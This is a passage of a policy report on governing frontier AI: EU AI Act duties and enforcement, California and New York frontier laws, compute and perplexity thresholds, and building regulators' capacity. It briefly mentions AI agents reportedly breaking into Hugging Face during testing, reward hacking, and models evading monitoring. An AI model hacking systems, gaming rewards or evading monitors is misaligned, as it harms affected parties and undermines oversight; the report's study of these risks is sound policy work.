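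Courts can use a standard even if no statute mentions it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings, and most tug owners didn't yet supply one. The court held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Ignoring a standard can therefore look careless, but a company that follows it won't necessarily win. Someone poisoned with help from the chemists' model would still have to convince a court that a third round of tests would have prevented the crime. After a mass poisoning, the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

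Public contracts have already made one NIST publication nearly compulsory for US defense contractors. The Department of Defense requires them to protect sensitive information according to NIST's security requirements, normally the version current when the department invites bids. When NIST revised the requirements in 2024, the department told its buyers to keep using the old version. This gave contractors more time but showed that officials can suspend an automatic update. Some contractors that falsely claimed to comply have paid millions of dollars in settlements.

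A contract for the chemists' model would need to require uplift tests on the public version as well as the version sold to the government, because a poisoner would use the public one.

### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The EU relies on a presumption of conformity, with a temporary arrangement until a standard exists. Article 53 gives every developer of a general-purpose model duties on documentation, copyright and training data, though some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against attack. These duties are broad, and Article 55 does not specify, for example, how often a developer must repeat an uplift test.

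The amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* gives developers three ways to show that they comply:

- They can follow a harmonised standard and receive the presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty.
- Until such a standard is published, they can rely on a code of practice.
- They can demonstrate "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses.

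Only the second and third options are available today. A code protects a developer less than a standard does because, as the European Parliament's research service points out, it carries no presumption of conformity. The Commission could accept that a developer had followed the code and still find that it had breached Article 55. A developer that stopped its uplift tests could try the third option, but it would have to convince the Commission that another measure served the same purpose.

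*Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, allows developers to rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". Neither article provides a transition period. A developer that had built its procedures around the code would therefore have to move to the standard or defend its old procedures as an adequate alternative. The standard should build on what has worked in the code, so that companies don't rewrite sound procedures for legal reasons alone.

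Article 56 governs the codes of practice. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the current code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Under the 2024 text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*, the Commission could also formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the paragraph of Article 56 that contained this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, but the new paragraph gives it no power to extend the code to everyone.

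### If no standard comes

Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which would carry the same presumption as a harmonised standard. A company that did not follow them would have to justify a solution that was at least equivalent. The Commission would consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states would vote on the draft.

The Commission can't do this whenever it likes. The European Commission's *Article 41* page lists the conditions, which for general-purpose models work as follows:

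1. The Commission must first have asked a European standards organisation for a harmonised standard.
2. The request must then have failed in one of four ways: no organisation accepted it, the standard missed its deadline, it dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights, or it didn't match the request.
3. The Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and nobody must expect one within a reasonable period.

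The first condition isn't met, because the Commission had made no request for general-purpose models by October 2026. Without a request, it can't start on common specifications, so waiting for the science to mature delays this fallback too. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 with a two-year deadline, and the standards bodies accepted it but missed the deadline, work on common specifications could start in early 2029.

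That is a good reason to make a request soon, even if the first one covers only the parts that are ready, such as test records and incident reports. But the Commission may be reluctant to use the power once it has it. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that officials were not considering common specifications for high-risk systems, even though the standards for them were already late. Common specifications also wouldn't solve the measurement problem, since Commission officials would need a reliable uplift test as much as a committee does.

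### The Code's safety and security chapter

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which contains ten commitments, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

The developer of the chemists' model would first write a safety and security framework. It would identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them, and decide whether they were acceptable. It must consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer would then apply safeguards, secure the model against theft, and send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. The remaining commitments are to assign responsibility for the risks, report serious incidents, and keep records and publish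 summaries where necessary.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the commitment on responsibility requires a company to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people who do these jobs must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. In the earlier example, where an engineer switched off a filter for one customer, the risk owner would be responsible for the exception, and the assurance staff should have a chance of finding it.

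A company can still choose fairly weak limits. The Code requires signatories to define and justify their own levels of acceptable risk, so two developers could test the same ability in the same way but set different thresholds for release. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* adds that the Code gives developers leeway by leaving some questions open, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents. However, the AI Office can demand a developer's reasoning and reject it, which readers of a purely voluntary framework cannot do.

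Signatories of the Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) identifies Meta as the most prominent developer outside the Code in May 2026. Refusing to sign doesn't release a company from Articles 53 and 55. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories receive more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and have to supply more detail.

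### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, including through its source code, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to keep testing than any penalty in the American state laws.

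The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. In its answers to developers' questions, the European Commission called these its "first tool of choice" and expected to intensify them after August. Discussions can reveal an honest mistake quickly, but the public learns little about what the two sides agreed. If a developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, as Christoph notes, which is a stronger step than discussion but milder than a fine. A promise to follow the three-monthly uplift standard could therefore become a legal duty for one company, without a harmonised standard or a new law.

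The Commission issued its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its vice-president responsible for technology reportedly confirmed they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions.

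In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission is therefore asking about conduct as well as paperwork, though its questions don't establish that either company broke the law.

The AI Office also needs information that developers would rather not volunteer. It has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers and a separate channel for companies that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who knew the uplift tests had stopped could use the whistleblower tool, and the software firm that sells the chemistry assistant could use the channel for companies.

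### What EN 18286 gives its followers

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard to carry a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, but it doesn't apply to the chemists' model. It describes a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Now that the Official Journal cites the standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Article 17 duty to have such a system, as far as the standard covers that duty.

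The presumption does not cover the product's accuracy, its resistance to attack or the quality of its training data, which are separate requirements. The postponed high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so for now EN 18286 is more useful for preparation than for legal protection.

The developer of the chemists' model could borrow procedures from EN 18286, such as those for controlling changes and correcting faults, but it would gain no presumption of conformity under Articles 53 or 55, because the duties in those articles belong to a different chapter of the Act. If the software firm turned its assistant into a tool for ranking applicants for laboratory jobs, it could use EN 18286 for its own duties as the provider of that tool. A customer who sees the standard's number in a brochure should therefore ask which product and which legal duty it concerns.

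### Standards under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days.

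The law does not require a framework to adopt any particular standard, so whether a better standard changes a developer's duty depends on how the developer worded its framework. For example, if a second edition of the uplift standard requires tests every month instead of every three months, the developer must follow the new schedule only if its framework commits it to do so.

| Sentence in the framework | Effect of the second edition |
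|---|---|
| "We follow the current edition of the uplift standard." | The developer has to test monthly. If it doesn't, it violates its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. |
| "We follow the first edition of the uplift standard." | Three-monthly tests are still enough. The yearly review is an occasion to adopt the new edition, but the developer can decline. |
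| "We take relevant standards into account where appropriate." | The developer can say that it considered monthly tests and decided against them. |

In the first case, the better standard raises the duty without a legislative vote. But the developer can avoid the stricter duty by changing its framework to the second sentence and publishing a reason. It could also have chosen ISO/IEC 42001 from the start, which requires no uplift test. An accurate description of that choice would satisfy much of the duty to explain how the developer uses standards, but the public would learn almost nothing from it about chemical weapons.

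The requirement is still useful because a developer that rejects the second edition has to do so in a document that competitors, journalists and officials can read. If the model later helps a poisoner, a court can ask why the developer considered monthly tests unnecessary. Ziosi and her co-authors describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and they say that how detailed frameworks must be is one of California's most important early decisions. If the state accepts sentences like the third, outsiders will have little to verify.

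SB 53 already contains a firmer link to outside documents, but only for incident reports. California's emergency agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow that document violates state law if it then fails to do so. Federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become enforceable in California. Extending this mechanism to capability tests would probably take new legislation, but the change would be modest.

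Another option would be "comply or explain". California could publish a short list of recognised testing standards and require developers to follow each one or give a specific reason for departing from it. A developer could still reject a bad test, but it could no longer justify that decision merely by calling it "appropriate".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That wording would have given standards considerable indirect force. If most careful developers tested for uplift every three months, a court could have treated releasing a model without those tests as evidence of an unreasonable risk.

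Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers now have to publish and follow a framework that includes how they use national and international standards. The three sentences in the table would therefore have much the same effect in New York. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, but the shorter deadline doesn't strengthen a weak testing standard.

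New York also creates an office for frontier models in its Department of Financial Services, with some power to make rules. Rules on how specifically a framework must describe its use of standards would be more useful than another general duty to consider them. The office would have to stay within its powers under the statute, and the statute doesn't restore the ban on unreasonable risk.

The states gave developers this freedom partly because standards for frontier models were immature. The freedom becomes harder to defend as tested standards appear, because developers could then ignore good methods.

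### The objection that private bodies would make law

A law that required developers to follow every future edition of a standard would prevent the weak choices that SB 53 permits. But it would also let a private committee, many of whose members work for companies, decide what conduct the law penalizes. This is most objectionable when those companies' competitors or customers must obey rules they had no part in writing.

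American courts have long distinguished between private groups that advise the government and private groups that make binding rules for others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest part of the coal industry set working hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court accepted a similar arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), in which a private company calculated figures for a telephone subsidy but a federal agency made the decisions.

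When a law enforces rules written by a private body, its survival in court can depend on whether a government agency has the power to change those rules. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against a horse-racing law because a private authority wrote the safety rules and the Federal Trade Commission could only check whether they were consistent with the statute. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission power to change the rules.

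A legislature can therefore adopt an existing edition of an uplift standard with little difficulty. It would be safer to require a public agency to accept, amend or reject each future edition. This review takes time, but the statute could set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, and keep the previous edition in force in the meantime. The agency would need enough expertise to disagree with the committee. Approving every edition automatically might formally reduce the legal problem, but it would not reduce the political one.

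SB 53 mostly avoids this objection because developers choose the standards they promise to follow. As described earlier, the drawback is that they can choose easy ones.

In the EU, defenders of harmonised standards reply that nobody has to follow them, that the Commission reviews the text before citing it, and that the courts can interpret it. The first reply is weaker in practice than in law, because a company that takes another route has to prove that its solution works, which can cost far more than buying and following the standard. The *James Elliott* judgment supports the third reply, since the Court of Justice agreed to interpret such standards. But judges are poorly placed to decide whether a standard's uplift test is scientifically sound, even if they can interpret it.

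A Dutch case about cigarettes shows the difficulty of turning a standard into a legal duty. EU law limits the tar and nicotine that cigarettes emit, as measured by ISO methods. Campaigners objected that smokers inhaled more than the test recorded, because their fingers and lips partly covered tiny filter holes that the measuring machine left open. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the reference to the ISO standards. It also held that standards not published in the Official Journal could not bind the general public, although they could bind companies that had access to them through the standards bodies.

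The ruling meant that the public didn't have to obey an unpublished text, but it didn't improve the measurement. The same problem would arise if a model scored badly in a laboratory but gave a persistent user much more help than its score suggested. This is another reason to let a regulator suspend a faulty test.

### A federal minimum for company frameworks

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that a public regulator decide what counts as an adequate safety framework. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would keep the state laws' requirement that developers publish frameworks, but add binding federal minimum standards for their contents.

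Each framework would have to cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. For each, the developer would describe its tests, explain why they are sufficient, set thresholds for action, and state when it would notify federal authorities. Regulators would draw on companies' practices, technical analysis from NIST's centre and independent research. Companies could contribute evidence but would not write the final standard.

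This largely answers the delegation objection, because a public authority makes the binding choice. It also closes the gap shown by the three sample sentences. A regulator could reject "where appropriate" as inadequate before anyone had to prove that the developer had broken its promise. The developer that stopped its uplift tests would face a separate check on whether it was following its framework. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help with these compliance checks, but never with deciding whether a framework is adequate.

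ARI would give developers no safe harbour, so following the federal standard would not protect them from liability under state law. This is the opposite of Ohio's approach, and it makes sense for a compulsory rule. Ohio has to offer companies something in exchange for voluntary compliance, whereas a federal regulator could impose penalties. Victims could still argue that a careful developer would have done more than the minimum. Developers object that they could spend heavily on meeting the federal standard and still not know what a jury would expect.

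State laws would also remain in force. Complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. If the federal standard required uplift tests every three months, California could still require them monthly. Developers would have to keep track of stricter state rules, but a weak federal standard would not prevent states from requiring more.

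ARI's most debatable idea is that the standards may change but must never allow lower safety margins than before. This would stop a company or a friendly regulator from quietly dropping an expensive safeguard, but the regulator must also be able to remove a test that doesn't work. ARI would allow technical requirements to loosen as safety science advances, provided that the public is no less protected. Someone would then have to compare how much protection the old and new tests provide, and both may be hard to measure. A practical rule would require whoever wants the cheaper test to prove that it protects the public at least as well, while letting the regulator immediately suspend any test that gives demonstrably false results.

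The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, whose length ARI leaves open. If a danger arose between revisions, senior officials could order a developer to halt a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is long enough to build a competent regulator, but several generations of models could appear in that time, so the more frequent revisions of the standards matter more than the expiry date.

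The proposal is not law, and Congress would have to provide the powers and money, but it could start from promises that developers have already made. Stelling and colleagues compared company frameworks and found that a company matching the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored about three times the median. A regulator could therefore ask far more of most developers while requiring only commitments that at least one company has already made.

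## Deciding which models a frontier regime covers

A federal minimum for safety frameworks would bind only some developers, so the statute would need a rule for deciding which ones. A test based on dangerous capability would fit the regime's purpose, but several duties have to start before anyone can measure that capability. If the developer of the chemists' model waits for test results before securing the weights, a thief may copy them first. A developer that the regime doesn't yet cover would also have no duty to run the tests that would bring it in.

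The first criterion therefore has to use something a developer knows beforehand and an official can check easily, even if it is only loosely related to danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

### Five candidates

| Criterion | What it measures | When it is known | How a developer could avoid it | How it ages |
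|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The computation that went into the model | Before training, from the plan | Learn from a larger model's outputs, or move effort to stages the rule doesn't count | Quickly, as the same ability takes less computation |
| Tested capability | Something close to the danger itself | After at least part of the training | Make little effort to bring out the model's full ability | Quickly, once models pass nearly every task |
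| Revenue or spending | The ability to pay for compliance | From last year's accounts or this year's budget | Put the model in a separate company | Slowly, with inflation and the price of chips |
| Number of users | How many people a fault could reach | After release | Sell through other firms, or keep the model for internal use | Slowly |
| Designation by an authority | Whatever the authority considers | Whenever the authority knows enough | Withhold information, or go to court | Slowly, if the staff keep up |

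Revenue is a sensible way to decide which companies can afford a yearly audit, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory can train a frontier model on investors' money before it has sold anything. User numbers can also miss dangerous models. A rule based on them would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which were still being tested. User numbers matter more for harms that grow with exposure, such as manipulation by a widely used assistant.

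Tested capability is the most relevant criterion and probably the hardest to maintain. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, find that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

An official designating a model can consider all this evidence, but developers can't plan around a decision the official hasn't made yet. The official also has to know that the model exists. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suspects that the EU's rules implicitly depend on having only a few well-known companies to watch. If many more companies could reach the frontier, the AI Office would have to decide which to examine first.

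### Counting operations

Training compute became the usual first criterion because anyone can estimate it with the formula used earlier for the chemists' model: six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Two of the six go into making a prediction, and four into working out how to correct it. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

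This is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. The model crosses it at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Nobody believes that a model becomes dangerous at that exact point, but the developer can calculate the total before renting any hardware, and a regulator can check it roughly against the hardware afterwards. For example, 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach 10^25 in about 29 days.

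The formula covers only the original training text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Suppose the developer adds no outside text, but has the smaller model write 2 trillion tokens of attempts and trains it on all of them. Writing them takes two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^23 in total, and training on them takes six, or 1.2 × 10^24. This brings the model's total to 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the line.

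The laws mostly account for this. California's SB 53 expressly counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the recitals of the AI Act count compute from training stages before release, including generating synthetic data. In practice, though, an outsider who knows only the model's size and its training text will underestimate the total, so a regulator needs records for every stage.

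The count excludes computation at the time of use. A 500-token answer from this model takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16, and a user who requests 100 such attempts and keeps the best one uses about 10^18. The training total is the same in each case. If the chemists' model could plan a synthesis only after long reasoning, a compute rule would treat it the same with or without that reasoning.

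A compute threshold can also miss a small model trained on the answers of a large one (distillation), which gains some of the large model's ability. If the small model has 20 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, its own training takes 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Counting the computation that produced the answers would help, but a developer that collected them through a competitor's public service wouldn't know how much was used.

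These gaps matter more than they did when legislators set the thresholds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. If the reported figure includes every stage the statute counts, most of a leading developer's recent models are not "frontier models" under the best-known state law.

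### The lines in current law

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An annex lists the factors the Commission should consider, including test results and the model's reach. It may presume that reach is high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

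SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the revoked US executive order on AI. A company that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must have a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. Ziosi and her co-authors describe the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by SB 53. New York's amended RAISE Act uses both of SB 53's thresholds, whereas the version passed in 2025 identified large developers by a $100 million threshold for training spending. Illinois also uses the $500 million revenue threshold for its audit rule.

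The EU's compute threshold is much lower than California's. The chemists' model, trained with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, is well over the EU threshold but reaches only about a quarter of California's. California would not require a framework from its developer unless the developer had also trained a much larger model.

The EU can also change its threshold faster. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. California's Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In New York and Illinois, too, changing a threshold set in statute normally requires legislation.

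It isn't obvious which way a compute threshold should move over time. If the computation needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it. But the biggest training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold catches more models that are no longer near the frontier. A legislature worried about danger would lower the threshold, while one that wanted to burden only a few leading companies would raise it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend being clear about the aim first and writing laws that allow the measure itself to be replaced, as well as the threshold changed.

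A relative threshold could avoid constant updating. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. That would suit a regime concerned only with new and unexpected abilities. It would be less suitable for preventing misuse, because a model would drop out of the regime as soon as a competitor trained one with more than ten times the computation, even though the older model would still help a poisoner as much as before.

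### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposals

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a different yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a passage continues with four tokens, and the model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

−(ln 1/2 + ln 1/4 + ln 1/2 + ln 1/4) / 4 ≈ 1.04

Perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A better model would have a lower perplexity. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2 and its log-perplexity would be 0.69.

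OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports its models' scores on a private set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics that the company had been posing for more than a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor models well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

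OpenAI published a second post on 30 November, co-written by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, according to A News. The company argued that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the criteria for passing the first should focus on whether people can monitor the model. It repeated that perplexity should be used alongside other evaluations.

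Neither text gives a number for the first limit or says who would enforce it. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not a proposed limit. Until developers agree on a figure, a test set and a standard of proof for monitoring, nobody can say whether a given model has crossed the limit.

Perplexity appeals to regulators because a developer can track it during training and forecast its final value, whereas compute is known before training and capability mostly afterwards. Perplexity also reflects improvements in method. If a developer finds a way to reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the computation, the new model counts as smaller under a compute rule but equal under a perplexity rule.

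*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity scores, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. If the acceleration is real, Caputo's suspicion in early 2025 that pretraining was reaching its limits was premature, though his warning about relying on compute alone holds up well.

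### Can companies compare their scores?

OpenAI's figures are averages per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models might give a 1,200-byte file the same probability, with a negative natural logarithm of 240. If one company's tokeniser cuts the file into 300 tokens and the other's cuts it into 400, the models score 0.80 and 0.60. The second model looks far better, although both predicted the file equally well. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models the same score, 0.29 bits per byte.

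No such conversion exists for differences in training data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict OpenAI's code better than one trained mainly on novels, even if the second is better at chemistry. OpenAI can't share its private code as a common test either, because any model trained on it would get an artificially good score.

Microsoft was able to compare its model with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokeniser and had permission to use the same test set. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the initiative and reported 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He added that other companies might need bits per byte and different test data. A public evaluator could keep a varied collection of unpublished text for this purpose and run every developer's model on it. Developers would have to give the evaluator access to their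 models as they were before reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's reply was friendly but more critical. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own curve and called loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool. His main objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, next to Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

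| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan works for a competitor, and the index scores are Anthropic's own. But OpenAI itself acknowledges, as a weakness of its proposal, that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

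A limit would also give developers, who now want high scores, a reason to seek low ones. They could lower a model's score by stopping the main training early and doing more reinforcement learning, or by training on less text of the kind in the test. Kaplan warns that shifting toward reinforcement learning could make models less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach an agent to maximize its reward at the expense of the task. He would rather combine capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up AI research, and auditors who work inside the company. Anthropic would also have developers wait a while before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

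This list covers more of the danger than perplexity does, but it sets no threshold that a small developer could check itself against before training. OpenAI's proposal sets one but covers less of the danger. Combining the two is easier than choosing between them, provided each is used for what it measures well.

### A cheap screen, then tests

A regime could use a cheap first screen to decide which models to test, and let the results decide the heavier duties. The screen would catch a model if any one of these conditions held:

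- The developer plans to use more than 10^25 operations, counting every stage of training.
- The developer builds on a model the regime already covers, or trains on large amounts of its output.
- During training, the model's score on the public evaluator's hidden text passes a set value.
- The authority designates the model, for example after an incident or a surprising benchmark result.

The developer of a model caught by the screen would have modest duties. It would notify the authority, protect the weights, keep records of computation and run a standard set of quick capability tests with the safeguards off. If the results were clearly below the agreed thresholds, it would only have to repeat the tests after major changes. If they were above the thresholds or inconclusive, the full regime would apply, with proven safeguards, outside audits and, for the highest risks, permission before release.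 The screen would require only one condition because each measure misses some models. If it required both high compute and low perplexity, it would miss any model that lacked one of them.

The EU already has part of this design, since it presumes that models over a threshold are covered, allows exceptions and can designate other models. But every model over the threshold has the same four duties under Article 55 unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. Under the two-step version, a large but harmless model would leave the heavier regime by passing tests, which would be fairer to its developer and let officials concentrate on more dangerous models.

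The number of models that need testing depends on how broad the screen is. Suppose developers release 1,000 foundation models a year and ten have a dangerous capability. A screen that catches nine of the ten and 5 per cent of the rest sends about 59 models to testing. A broader screen that catches all ten and 20 per cent of the rest sends 208. NIST's centre had done only some 40 evaluations by May 2026, so developers would have to run most of the tests themselves, with officials repeating a sample.

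The tighter screen misses one dangerous model. Testing 20 of the 941 unscreened models at random would have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Officials would do better to test models just below the threshold, models with unusually good benchmark scores for their size, and open-weight models.

Revenue would matter less here than in the state laws. It could determine who pays for the tests and how often outside auditors visit, but low revenue wouldn't exempt a developer from testing, because the help a model could give a poisoner doesn't depend on what its developer earns. If a university's or start-up's model crossed the screening threshold, the public evaluator could test it for free.

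The authority could also use the test results to adjust the screen's threshold. If models that had barely crossed it turned out to be dangerous, the threshold would be too high and the authority should lower it. If the smallest 20 models caught in a year all passed easily, the authority could raise it a little. But 20 passes are weak evidence, so the authority should be more cautious about raising the threshold than lowering it. It needs the legal power to do either without a new statute.

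## Preparing the public bodies that would run a frontier regime

A screen for frontier models needs an authority that can receive notices, repeat tests and act on the results. Suppose a law creates one, and the next day the developer of the chemists' model reports a worrying chemistry score. If the authority has nobody who can interpret the score and no secure place to repeat the test, it can make little use of its legal powers. Governments can prepare most of what the authority needs before they decide how strict the rules will be.

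### What the authority needs on its first day

| Need | EU | UK | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of developers and models | Developers must notify the Commission of models above the compute threshold | No legal duty | None for models | None |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | No legal duty | Compulsory, normally within 15 days | Voluntary |
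| Access before release | Reports from companies that signed the code | By agreement | None | By agreement |
| Trained evaluators | Staff of the AI Office | The AI Security Institute | Plans for private verifiers | A small team at NIST's centre |
| Protection for staff who report problems | A whistleblower tool and a ban on retaliation | General employment law | A ban on retaliation in SB 53 | No law specific to AI companies |
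| Graded powers | Information requests, tests, orders, fines and withdrawal | None for the institute | Penalties of up to $1 million | None designed for frontier models |

The register is the easiest item to start early, because developers could join voluntarily and it doesn't require settling a scientific dispute first. The entry for the chemists' model would list the computation used at each stage of training, the earlier model it builds on, how customers get access, and a phone number for someone who can shut it down at night. An authority could check a sample of these phone numbers by calling ten of them on a Sunday.

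Evaluators take longer to train. A new team could practise on older models whose abilities are well known, or on copies in which a colleague has planted weaknesses, and count how many it finds.

Governments disclose little about their secure facilities. In the United States, FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging NIST's centre into a "CAISI+" with specialist staff and its own high-security computers. But an institute that held several companies' model weights would be a tempting target for thieves. To reduce that risk, it could run most tests on the developers' machines and use its own only when the developer must not see the test questions.

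Protecting staff who report problems requires no new science. The law should also give the authority powers between sending a letter and banning a model, because an authority with only those two options will mostly send letters. These powers could include repeating a test, ordering a particular safeguard or delaying a release.

### One incident, several reports

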